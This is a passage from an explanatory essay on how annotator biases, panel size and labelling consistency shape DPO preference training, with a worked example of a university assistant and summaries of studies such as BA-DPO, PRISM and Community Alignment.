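Suppose all three annotators have a taste for short replies that adds one point to a short reply's score. When two replies are equally good, the short one wins 73% of the time. Ten times as many labels from the same people would only make the estimate of that 73% more precise. The DPO loss doesn't separate taste from quality, so the taste becomes part of the score, and at $\beta=0.1$ the optimal policy favours the short reply by about 22,000 to 1.

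This can happen even when the annotators don't influence one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, show that averaging independent judgements does not remove a persistent shift in one direction. They suspect that working conditions can cause such shifts, since people under strain may reward different replies. For example, three officials who label during the same enrolment week might all lose patience with long replies. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but reports no experiment.

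A second reader may not catch an annotator's mistake. *JABER* (2026) gives the example of an annotator who prefers a longer but wrong answer and a second reader who approves the label because she also likes long answers.

### Planting a bias and removing it

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, tested whether DPO learns a bias that annotators share. They took 7,177 pairs of replies from a public dataset and ended most of the replies with a signature whose first name was typical of women or men and of white or black Americans. Sixty simulated annotators then voted, four on each pair. Their votes depended on the quality of the replies and on a planted bias towards woman-coded and black-coded names, which averaged about one point of score for each. One group of 20 annotators slightly favoured white-coded names instead. The experiment uses the names as markers that can be traced through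 training, and does not measure human prejudice.

Before preference training, the models signed with each kind of name about half the time. After DPO with $\beta=0.1$, they assigned a probability of 96% to 99% to the favoured kinds, even though one group leaned the other way.

Bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO) adds one number per annotator, $\theta_k$, for how much annotator $k$ favours an attribute that the developer has declared in advance:

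$$P_k(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)+\theta_k[\delta(y_1)-\delta(y_2)]\big)$$

Here $\delta(y)$ is 1 if reply $y$ has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. The developer fits $\theta_k$ together with the model and discards $\theta_k$ after training. If a winning reply has the attribute that annotators favour, the bias term accounts for part of the win, so the model learns less from that label than from one where a reply wins against the bias. A simpler version uses one $\theta$ for the whole panel.

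Ferrara and colleagues also tested the method on MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 real people made 30,847 judgements, excluding ties. They declared length in one set of runs and formatting in another. A reply counted as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other reply, and as formatted if it contained Markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold type. The table shows results for the version with a single $\theta$.

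| Habit | Model | Before | After DPO | After BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman-coded signature | Qwen 0.5B | 50% | 96% | 55% |
| | Llama 8B | 47% | 97% | 49% |
| Black-coded signature | Qwen 0.5B | 52% | 99% | 61% |
| | Llama 8B | 52% | 99% | 56% |
| Average length, tokens | Qwen 0.5B | 289 | 385 | 341 |
| | Llama 8B | 310 | 378 | 344 |
| Replies with Markdown | Qwen 0.5B | 58% | 62% | 59% |
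| | Llama 8B | 56% | 57% | 54% |

Across both versions, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift that DPO had learned from the planted biases, and 45% to 51% of the added length. The test with planted biases favours BA-DPO because the simulated votes came from the same formula that BA-DPO fits. Results were similar on a third model, Mistral 7B, though the length figure was much less certain.

When only one of two replies was long, or only one used Markdown, the real annotators chose that reply about 73% of the time. DPO made the model's replies much longer but changed how often they contained Markdown by less than the measurement uncertainty. The model's implied scores still picked up the preference for Markdown, and they predicted the annotators' choices better when the replies differed in formatting. BA-DPO closed that gap in prediction on the small model and halved it on the larger one.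 A preference in the labels can therefore affect a model's scores without visibly changing its replies, and the size of the preference doesn't show whether the replies will change.

The signatures also show how far from the formula's optimum training can stop. When two replies differed only in a name's gender coding, the simulated annotators' votes implied final odds of about 13,000 to 1, but the small model had reached 27 to 1 after 1,000 training steps. That is still a probability of 96%, so most users would hardly notice the difference.

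### What the correction has to assume

The developer has to name the bias in advance, and a program has to be able to detect it in the text. A program can easily count words but would struggle to detect the communications officer's idea of a professional tone. Leaving out one bias can also make the correction of another less effective. When Ferrara and colleagues named only the gender-coded habit, the method removed just 28% of it, and the race-coded habit stayed at 99%. Similarly, R-DPO, an older method that penalises only length, cut the small model's replies to 138 tokens at its published strength, but the share with Markdown rose to 70%.

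A harder problem is that we cannot tell from the labels whether a shared preference is a bias. Lowering every $\theta_k$ by some amount and raising the score of every reply with the attribute by the same amount leaves the predicted labels unchanged. If all the annotators prefer long replies, they may share a bias, or long replies may be better. Someone has to decide which, and Ferrara and colleagues call this a normative choice.

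By default, BA-DPO returns the model to the reference model's behavior. For the university, this would treat the vendor's usual length as neutral, which is hard to justify. On MultiPref, the reference models had been trained to imitate the replies that most annotators chose, so they may already have learned some of the annotators' preference for longer replies. A developer can set a target instead. Half is reasonable for names in a signature, but nobody knows the right average length for a reply about withdrawal deadlines.

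Comparing individual annotators is easier in principle, because the labels determine the differences between their $\theta_k$. In the planted test, the estimates correlated with the true biases at 0.95 and 0.98. But the proof requires annotators to be linked by pairs that they have both judged, and the university's three annotators share none. If the university collected shared pairs, it would have a numerical estimate of each named colleague's bias, which Ferrara and colleagues advise treating as personal data.

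Methods for handling disagreement don't solve this problem. One such method, Group-DRO, gives more weight to the groups whose labels the model fits worst. It removed only 4% to 18% of the planted shift and none of the added length, because it has little to correct when every group leans the same way.

### Why the chosen answers matter most

A chosen reply gives the model something to move towards, but making a rejected reply less likely doesn't specify which of the countless other replies should replace it. If only two replies were possible, chosen and rejected replies would matter equally, because making one less likely would make the other more likely by the same amount.

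Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tested how the quality of the chosen and rejected replies affects an 8-billion-parameter model. They collected five replies to each prompt, had a reward model rank them, and trained on different pairs. Before DPO, the model scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of conversational answers. In training on about 41,600 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, using better chosen replies raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5 when the rejected reply was always the worst of the five. When the chosen reply was always the best and only the rejected one varied, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5.

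A larger difference in quality between the two replies seems to help mainly because the chosen reply tends to be better. Widening the difference while keeping the chosen replies the same added only 0.8 to 1.4 points, whereas using better replies as the chosen ones, with a similar difference, added 7.1 to 8.7 points.

Pan and colleagues also show mathematically that DPO comes close to plain imitation of the chosen replies when those replies are fixed and the model keeps generating the rejected ones itself. In their experiments on the UltraFeedback prompts, DPO and imitation scored nearly the same (37.6 and 35.8). All of this evidence comes from reward-model scores and standard benchmarks, so applying it to a university's preferences about replies is an inference.

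If it does carry over, the people who write or select the chosen replies have the most influence on the assistant. In the Stanford probability course, these were the TAs who wrote their own feedback, since their texts won most comparisons. At the invented university nobody writes replies, so the annotators share this influence with whoever supplies the drafts. The registrar has limited influence through rejecting misleading drafts, because a rejection teaches the model little about what to write instead.

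The chosen reply isn't always the better one. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) scored five public preference datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, its scores matched the recorded choice in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Some of these mismatches may reflect the reward model's biases, but where the label is wrong, DPO trains the assistant towards the worse reply.

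### From deadlines to distress

Most of the university's 3,000 prompts concern deadlines, forms and fees. But a student might write, "I can't cope with statistics or anything else right now. Is it too late to drop?" If the model applies the panel's preference for short replies here too, it will give her the deadline and a link without addressing her distress.

The habits a model learns carry over to new questions of a familiar kind. Ferrara and colleagues measured length and signatures on 300 prompts held out of training. But those prompts came from the same sources as the training data, so the results don't show what happens when the situation changes.

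Labels on one subject can affect a model's answers on another, but the effect depends on the model. Djuhera and colleagues trained two models with DPO on pairs about programming only. Llama 3.1 8B improved at programming, but its score fell from 55% to 45% on a test of school science questions and from 60% to 53% on a test of everyday common sense. Its score on a test of truthfulness rose from 47% to 56%. Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on the same pairs, hardly changed on any of these three tests. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) likewise reports that DPO on hh-rlhf lowered scores on unrelated tests of common sense and mathematics. These experiments measured ability, so they don't show whether labels on one subject could also change tone, for example by making an assistant curt with an upset student.

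It is thus a conjecture that the registrar's brevity would spread to the model's replies to students in distress. One reason to expect it is that the same weights produce every reply, so an update that shortens answers about deadlines can shorten others too. The student's message also contains a question about a deadline, so it resembles the training prompts. But the starting model has probably learned to answer distressed people differently, and DPO may teach it to be brief only when a question is routine. Labels on suitable prompts could teach that distinction, but if one prompt in a hundred came from a student in distress, the university would have only 30 such labels, ten from each annotator.

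Published research is of little help here. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that there is less direct public evidence about preference ranking for supportive conversations than about the strain of labelling harmful content. The spread could also go in the opposite direction. If a panel rewarded long, sympathetic replies, the assistant might write a student in crisis three paragraphs of sympathy before giving the number to call.

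## Would other annotators have set a different standard?

The invented university picked a registrar, an adviser and a communications officer because they were available. If a librarian, a lecturer and a second-year student had judged the same 3,000 pairs, the assistant might have learned to write longer replies, or it might have been much the same. The result depends on how much people in the university's community differ and on how the university found its three annotators.

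### Sampling error with three annotators

Consider only pairs in which a short and a long reply give the same correct facts. Each member of the community picks the short reply with some probability of her own, and the university wants to know the average of these probabilities. Let $\tau$ (tau) be their standard deviation, which measures the spread between people. Let $\sigma$ (sigma) be the standard deviation of one person's labels around her own average, which measures the noise within a person. If the university draws $k$ people at random and each gives $n$ labels, the variance of the panel's average is

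$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{\tau^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma^2}{kn}.$$

One annotator's average can differ from the community's because she is an unusual person, which adds $\tau^2$ to the expected squared error, or because she has judged only $n$ pairs, which adds $\sigma^2/n$. Averaging over $k$ people divides both terms by $k$, while collecting more labels per person shrinks only the second.

Suppose people in the community choose the short reply half the time on average, and $\tau$ is 0.15, so that roughly two-thirds of them choose it between 35% and 65% of the time. Binary labels then have a total variance of 0.25, of which $\tau^2$ accounts for 0.0225 and $\sigma^2$ for the remaining 0.2275. For three annotators with 1,000 labels each, the variance of their average label is $0.0225/3+0.2275/3000\approx 0.0076$, and its square root, the standard error, is about 0.087.

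| Annotators | Labels each | Total labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.087 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 0.087 |
| 10 | 300 | 3,000 | 0.048 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 0.039 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 0.029 |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 0.012 |

Ten times as many labels from the same three people make no visible difference to the estimate of what the community prefers, because 99% of its variance comes from which people were chosen. Thirty people with ten labels each give a better estimate than three people with 10,000 each. The university's 3,000 labels measure the community's preferences about as precisely as one label each from 33 people drawn at random.

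Training exaggerates majorities, so even an error of 0.087 matters a great deal if it moves the panel to the other side of 50%. If the community picks the short reply 55% of the time, about 28% of random three-person panels will pick it less than half the time, and DPO will then push the assistant towards the long reply. With 300 annotators this would almost never happen.

The value of 0.15 is invented, and the true one could be much larger. In the earlier example with weights, each of the four judges would make the same choice every time they saw a pair like the statistics one. If everybody were that consistent, a community divided 55 to 45 would have a $\tau$ of about 0.5, and most members of a random panel of three would hold the minority view 43% of the time.

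All of this assumes that the annotators were drawn at random, but the university chose three administrators. Suppose that administrators in general pick the short reply 65% of the time while the community picks it 50% of the time. The formula leaves out this gap, and hiring more administrators wouldn't close it. Using 300 administrators instead of three would reduce the typical error only from 0.17 to 0.15, whereas ten people drawn at random from the whole community would typically be off by about 0.05. The university couldn't detect the problem from its labels, since they all come from administrators.

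The formula applies when the university wants to know what its community prefers. If the university wants the labels to extend the provost's policy or settle when the deadline fell, it needs annotators who know the policy or the calendar, and choosing annotators at random would make the labels worse.

### Swapping the labellers

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) used a screening test to find labellers for InstructGPT who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful outputs. The test was presumably marked against the researchers' own judgments, so it probably favoured candidates who agreed with them. The researchers acknowledged that InstructGPT reflects their own preferences as well as the labellers'. When OpenAI announced the model, it also listed its customers and its usage policies as influences, and said that these sources don't guarantee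 alignment with "any broader group".

To test whether the result depended on who the labellers were, the researchers hired a second set through the same two firms, without a screening test, and used none of their labels for training. The new labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original ones did. The researchers also divided the original labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by labellers in the held-out group, compared with 72.4% for those in the training groups. Any two labellers agreed about 73% of the time, so neither figure could have been much higher.

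These results make it unlikely that InstructGPT had merely learned the quirks of a few individuals. But GPT-3 was an easy baseline to beat because it hadn't been trained to follow instructions, and people with quite different tastes in length or tone could all prefer a model that does what they ask. The test with five groups is more demanding, though its average accuracy can hide disagreement concentrated on a few topics. Accuracy would have dropped by the same 2.8 points if the left-out labellers had held exactly the opposite preferences on one prompt in sixteen and the same preferences on the rest. Each reward model in that test also learned from about 32 people rather than three.

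Small panels are common even for datasets meant to serve a whole country. For *INDOPREF*, Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) used 17 annotators to build a preference dataset for Indonesian, a language with over 200 million speakers. Eleven were students, six were professionals, and nine of the 17 studied or worked in IT. They judged replies to 522 prompts, which yielded 4,099 pairs. Wiyono and colleagues list the small number of annotators and their narrow demographic range as limitations, and warn that the labels may not represent the Indonesian population.

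Different annotators would not have changed every part of that standard. The scoring guide gives full marks in mathematics to a correct answer with complete steps, and few Indonesians would object to that. For sensitive questions, it gives the highest score to a neutral reply that avoids controversial stances and either fully explains the refusal or suggests something else. An annotator who prefers frank answers must still score them lower. The people who wrote the guide set that part of the standard, and 1,700 annotators following it would have applied the same rule. The 17 had more influence when they picked the reply they liked best overall.

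### What people disagree about

Two much larger studies asked people around the world which answers they preferred. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries. Participants first rated how important various qualities were to them in an AI model. Most then held six conversations on subjects they chose: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered each opening message. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with their favourite. The researchers recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100. They gave participants no guidelines on what makes a good answer.

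Participants largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They disagreed much more about how important it is for a model to be aligned with values (average 54, standard deviation 26). Part of this difference arises because ratings near the top of the scale have less room to spread.

People also rated answers differently even when they asked the same question. Seven religious and seven irreligious participants opened with some version of "Does God exist?", and their preferences diverged. The ranking of models changed with the subject and with participants' region. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among African participants than overall.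 Some regional shifts may be chance, since results from random samples of 100 people varied so much that the ten best models were hard to separate.

The invented university can learn little from PRISM about how people differ over short and long replies, because the researchers told the models to keep every answer to 50 words or fewer so that length would not sway the ratings.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The 60 prompts were mostly ordinary requests, such as tips on productivity or help with a difficult conversation. For each prompt, participants chose among four short answers. One was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had selected the other three to represent the two ends and the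 middle of a contrast in values.

They focused on two contrasts from earlier research on world values. One sets religion, family and authority against reason and individual choice ("traditional" against "secular-rational"). The other sets economic and physical security against autonomy and diversity ("survival" against "self-expression"). In all five countries, most people's scores lay near the middle, but a substantial share fell into each of the four combinations. On these everyday prompts, people's scores varied within countries, but the two contrasts did not explain differences between countries.

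It is hard to estimate $\tau$ from this survey. Each participant saw 20 prompts, of which about 14 concerned these two contrasts. The main analysis leaves out every choice of the default answer, which Americans chose 61% of the time. If the prompts divide evenly, an American's score on each contrast therefore rests on about three choices. Even if people picked at random among the three remaining answers, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the variation that Zhang and colleagues report must be noise in each person's choices rather than differences between people, and their published charts don't show how much.

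### Small panels that choose for everyone

PRISM also tested directly what happens when a few people decide for a population. It drew many panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from census-matched samples of Britain and the United States, found the model each panel rated highest on average, and checked how the whole sample had rated that model.

Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. In the American sample, panels of 100 appeared better than smaller ones because, whatever the target average rating, they were at least as likely to pick a model that reached it.

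The panel's makeup also mattered. A hundred American men made worse choices for the population than a hundred people drawn from the whole sample. A hundred white Americans made slightly better choices for the population as a whole than a representative hundred did, but worse choices for everyone who was not white. An institution that checked only the average would have missed this. The university could face a similar problem if it tested its assistant on all students together and most had no trouble with English or the university's procedures.

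No choice of panel would have satisfied everyone. When participants saw the most popular model alongside three others, they rated it highest more often than the 25% expected by chance, but at most 45% of the time.

The experiment supports the formula only loosely. Participants held about six conversations each and rated a random selection of models, so a panel of ten supplied about eleven opening ratings per model. Small panels therefore had few ratings as well as few people, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. Its panels also chose among finished models, whereas the university's annotators shape a new one.

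### When the drafts leave nothing to disagree about

Other annotators can set a different standard only if the drafts differ enough for them to choose differently. Zhang and colleagues gave 21 language models the same 60 prompts as their human participants and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the two contrasts. In English, almost all the models gave secular-rational and self-expression answers. The range of the models' scores covered only 41% of the participants' scores.

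That figure probably understates how widely the models appeal, because it again leaves out the times people chose Llama's default answer. People chose that answer over three alternatives from 35% of the time in India to 61% in the United States. A fairer conclusion is that many people are content with what models usually write, and that the rest will rarely find what they want among the drafts.

This narrowness is a problem for someone collecting labels, even if most people don't mind it. When a model wrote four answers to the same prompt independently, on average only 15% of the sets of four contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a survival one. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", these shares rose to 60% and 53%.

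They then tested whether a model could learn such preferences from training on PRISM's prompts. GPT-4o played an annotator who always favoured one end of a contrast, for example the traditional answer. DPO and three other methods barely changed the assistant when models had written the drafts independently, even when the drafts came from 21 different models. With the deliberately varied drafts, the fine-tuned models beat the original model in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o also judged these comparisons, so they show what a model can learn from the drafts rather than what people would prefer.

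The university's two drafts about dropping statistics have the same weakness, so neither a student on the panel nor the registrar could have taught the assistant how often petitions succeed by choosing between them. Similar drafts would also distort any attempt to measure $\tau$. If both replies on every screen had nearly the same length and tone, most labels would be guesses, and the university might conclude that its community has no strong views about length or tone.

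Zhang and colleagues used varied drafts to collect a dataset called Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and the median annotator made 67 of them. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare different people's choices on the same prompt. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. Many later models learned a standard set by far fewer people. Zhang and colleagues count 115 annotators behind Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, 28 of whom provided most of the labels, and 28 annotators behind PKU-SafeRLHF.

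### Training on different people's ratings

Differences between annotators' labels matter to users only if they change how the trained model behaves. Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender, using five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The answers came from a small model without safety training, so many were unpleasant. On average, about three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed about 85% of the time.

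Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more so than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they are probably differences in odds rather than in points on the scale.

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train separate versions of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. GPT-4o-mini scored the results:

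| Ratings used for training | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's rather than men's | Toxicity | 0.035 lower |
| Liberals' rather than conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher |
| White rather than Black participants' | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher |

So changing the annotators changed the assistant slightly, but far less than training it on ratings at all. Training on everybody's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, about seven times the difference between women's and men's ratings.

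This may be too reassuring for a panel of three. Each group had dozens or hundreds of people, so individual leanings partly cancelled out, and raters within a group disagreed a good deal. Two panels of three can differ by more than the average woman differs from the average man.

Another difficulty is that GPT-4o-mini, whose judgements matched those of human experts 85% of the time, scored every model by a single idea of emotional awareness. If conservatives and liberals mean different things by the term, each group might have preferred the model trained on its own ratings. Nobody asked them, so the experiment shows that the models differed but not which one served its own group better.

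Ali and colleagues also compared ways of combining ratings when people disagreed. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, averaging them by 0.229, taking a majority vote by 0.158, using a single rater's score by 0.146, and using only answers on which all raters agreed by 0.039. They take this as evidence that disagreement carries useful information. Some of the benefit may come from having more data, since there were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 different answers, and few answers were unanimous. But averaging leaves at most one score per answer, just as picking a single rater does, and it still reduced toxicity much more, so using more than one person's rating of each answer seems to have helped.

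### Does one university vary less than five countries?

A university's leaders could object that their staff and students have more in common than 15,000 strangers on four continents. Members of a university share rules and a vocabulary, and most of their questions to the assistant are about deadlines and fees rather than religion or gender. PRISM's participants agreed that facts and helpfulness are important, and a student asking about a deadline mostly needs those.

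The objection is sound for questions of fact, where $\tau$ should be close to zero. It is weaker for length, sympathy and how much information to volunteer. Zhang and colleagues found variety within countries rather than between them, so having everyone in one country would remove little of it. A campus also includes people of different sexes, politics and ethnic backgrounds, the differences that Ali and colleagues could detect in trained models. Even people in the same profession can disagree. The eight academic advisers who reviewed AdvisorX's drafts worked in one department and still disagreed about how much detail a student needs.

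None of these large studies drew participants from a single institution or measured disagreement over how to answer routine administrative questions, so the university's true $\tau$ could be well below 0.15. If it were 0.075, three random annotators would have a standard error of 0.044, still larger than the 0.032 for 30 people with ten labels each. Administrators could also have a low $\tau$ among themselves and still disagree with students.

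The university could find out for about the cost of its present labels. It could draw 100 people at random from its lists of students and staff and have them all judge the same 30 pairs of drafts, which would answer real questions and differ clearly in length, warmth or detail. At two minutes a pair, this would take each person an hour and produce 3,000 labels. If everyone had the same underlying chance of picking the shorter reply, the share of shorter replies each person picked would have a standard deviation of at most about 0.09 across people. With a $\tau$ of 0.15, it would be around 0.17. The three administrators should judge these pairs too, so that the university can see how far their choices differ from the average and on which kinds of question. Applicants are on neither list and would need a separate sample.

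Even if the panel's standard differs from the community's, the difference might not affect the finished assistant. To check, the university could train two assistants from the same starting model, one on the administrators' labels and one on an equal number of labels from the random sample. Students who had not labelled anything could then compare the replies without knowing which assistant wrote them.

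## Does agreement among annotators show that the labels are right?

If the three administrators judged the same 100 pairs and nearly always chose the same reply, this would show only that they apply a similar standard, not that their labels are right. When a question has one right answer, disagreement proves that at least one of them is wrong, but they can also all agree on a wrong answer. When the question is what the community prefers, they can agree with one another and still differ from the people they serve. Coyne therefore recommends agreement as a check only on labels that apply the designers' judgement or report a fact.

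### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Two people who labelled at random would also agree some of the time, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if the two people labeled independently, each using every label as often as they really do. As with Fleiss's kappa in the comparison of tutors, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

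The correction can be large, as figures in *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) illustrate. The researchers wanted to teach AI agents not to disclose private details when sending emails and messages on people's behalf. They recruited 599 people through Prolific to compare pairs of model-written messages for 1,350 invented situations. Annotators marked whether each message leaked sensitive information and whether it omitted something the task needed, then chose the better message or called a tie.

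Two annotators gave the same answer about omissions 75.8% of the time. But annotators marked an omission in only 16.5% of messages. Two people marking omissions at random at that rate would both mark one in 2.7% of messages ($0.165^2$) and both mark none in 69.7% ($0.835^2$), so they would agree on about 72.4%. Kappa is therefore $(0.758-0.724)/(1-0.724)$, or about 0.12.

| Question | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
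|---|---|---|---|
| Does the message omit something needed? | 75.8% | 72% | 0.120 |
| Does it leak sensitive information? | 78.4% | 51% | 0.558 |
| Which message is better, or is it a tie? | 78.1% | 44% | 0.606 |

The raw figures are almost equal, but kappa is lower for omissions, which Tamber and colleagues attribute mainly to their rarity. Rarity does lower kappa, but the annotators also rarely found the same omissions. The figures imply that when one annotator marked an omission, a second also marked it only about 27% of the time, compared with about 81% for leaks. One reason is that annotators didn't see the emails and files the agent had consulted, so they noticed an omission mainly when the other message contained the missing item.

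Labels with a low kappa can still be useful. The researchers labelled 60 of the messages themselves, and the annotators' majority verdict matched theirs with a kappa of 0.39 for omissions and 0.62 for leaks. Combining several weak judgements seems to have recovered some information, although the researchers' "gold" labels are also human judgements.

When one label is very common, kappa can become meaningless. For *PairPref* (2026), a test of how assistants use what they remember about a user's preferences, two people checked 200 pairs of situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of them, but kappa was 0.

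Kappa also depends on how the university records a choice. Suppose each administrator picks the shorter reply nine times out of ten, whatever the question, and the screen shows it on the left or right at random. Any two administrators then agree 82% of the time. If the university records their choices as "left" or "right", chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. If it records the same choices as "short" or "long", chance agreement is 82% and kappa is 0. A respectable kappa could therefore come entirely from a shared preference for shorter replies, and the university would notice only if it calculated kappa both ways.

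### Why annotators agree

Some questions are clearer than others. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them made the same choice 71.4% of the time. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among more than two annotators, was 0.503 for reports on law and regulation, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts.

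Developers can also raise agreement by selecting clear cases. Tamber and colleagues kept a pair only if at least two of three model judges picked the same message. After committing to their labels, annotators saw an AI-written list of what each message contained and could change their labels. Both steps probably raised agreement above what the annotators would have reached unaided on randomly drawn messages.

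At the university, the administrators might agree because their offices share a house style, such as answering only the question asked. A supervisor who reviews early labels and corrects any that differ from her own would raise agreement further. That is a success if the labels are meant to apply her policy, but it would not be evidence of what students prefer. If the panel chose the short reply in 90 of 100 pairs and most students preferred the long one in 60 of the 100, the two groups would differ in at least 50 pairs, however closely the administrators agreed with each other.

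High agreement helps rule out noise. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested language models as judges, and the scores of its nine human raters correlated at 0.967 on average. The paper infers that differences among the raters are unlikely to explain any large gap between people and models. This is reasonable, but nine raters from elsewhere might have agreed just as closely on different scores.

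### Answers with no opinion behind them

Agreement statistics don't show whether annotators had a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often have none, especially on questions about values. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. People without an opinion answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

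Ghafouri and colleagues place annotators' answers on a spectrum from no opinion to a settled preference, and distinguish four kinds. In each example below, one person scored the same reply out of 100 on different occasions.

| Kind of answer | What happens | Example | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but has to answer | A stock greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
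| Constructed preference | She forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | A non-committal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | She misreads the reply or misunderstands the task | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
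| Genuine preference | She has a real view, though perhaps not a settled one | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | Train on it |

They propose four tests of whether an answer reflects a preference:

- *Time*: does the annotator give the same answer when she sees the item again later?
- *Framing*: does her answer survive a change of wording that leaves the meaning alone?
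- *Order*: does she choose the same reply when the two swap places?
- *Related items*: do her answers to different questions about the same value fit together?

An annotator can pass all four checks and still interpret the criterion differently from her colleagues. If she always takes "helpful" to mean informative and a colleague always takes it to mean supportive, both are consistent. To detect this difference, the university would have to interview them or compare how different groups respond to particular items.

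### How often people contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in the PRISM dataset, which includes ratings of chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They paired similar items rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found inconsistencies in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

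Both percentages include differences that may not be self-contradictions. In PRISM, only 44 of the 136 pairs involved exactly the same prompt, reply and model. In 70 of the others, the replies were not identical, so different scores may have been reasonable. In PluriHarms, the comparisons came from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these the researchers expected people to rate one prompt as more harmful than the other. By the classification in their appendix, 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases came from annotators who rated the expected prompt as more harmful.

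The other three pairs of prompts in PluriHarms are a better test because each pair makes the same request in different words. An annotator's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of these comparisons and by more than 30 points in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

The researchers classified the 44 exact repeats from PRISM as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artifacts and one genuine but unsettled preference. The non-attitudes were all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, and seven of the eight factual cases. This pattern is partly a result of the method, because the researchers considered whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about such content. PRISM's participants also saw several models' replies together, so a reply's score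 may have depended on the others shown with it. The 44 cases include only repeats with large differences, so they can't show how common such differences are.

The factual cases matter for the university, because most of its prompts are factual too, and similar drafts leave its annotators guessing.

### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

To study the effect on combined labels, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts by subject, such as self-harm or privacy. For each person and subject, they divided the variance of her ratings within that subject by the variance expected for a random set of her ratings. A low ratio means that she gives similar ratings to prompts on the same subject, which they treat as consistency.

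The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the other half. The paper reports that for 18.6% of prompts, removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. It infers that inconsistent annotators tend to be more lenient, so their inconsistency doesn't simply average out.

The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, although the paper's abstract presents them as the shift in mean ratings from filtering. If each half supplied the same number of ratings, removing one half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points. For the flipped verdicts, the appendix describes a simulation that drew five annotators for each prompt. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 verdicts changed when it drew only from the consistent half, and 11 changed when it drew only from the inconsistent half.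 The appendix doesn't show how these counts lead to 18.6%, or how many verdicts would change after removing a random half.

The link with leniency may also come partly from how consistency is measured. An annotator who gives nearly every prompt about self-harm a score of 100 has a high average and very little variance within that subject, so she would count as both strict and consistent, whether or not she had thought about the differences between the prompts.

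### Unusual but real views

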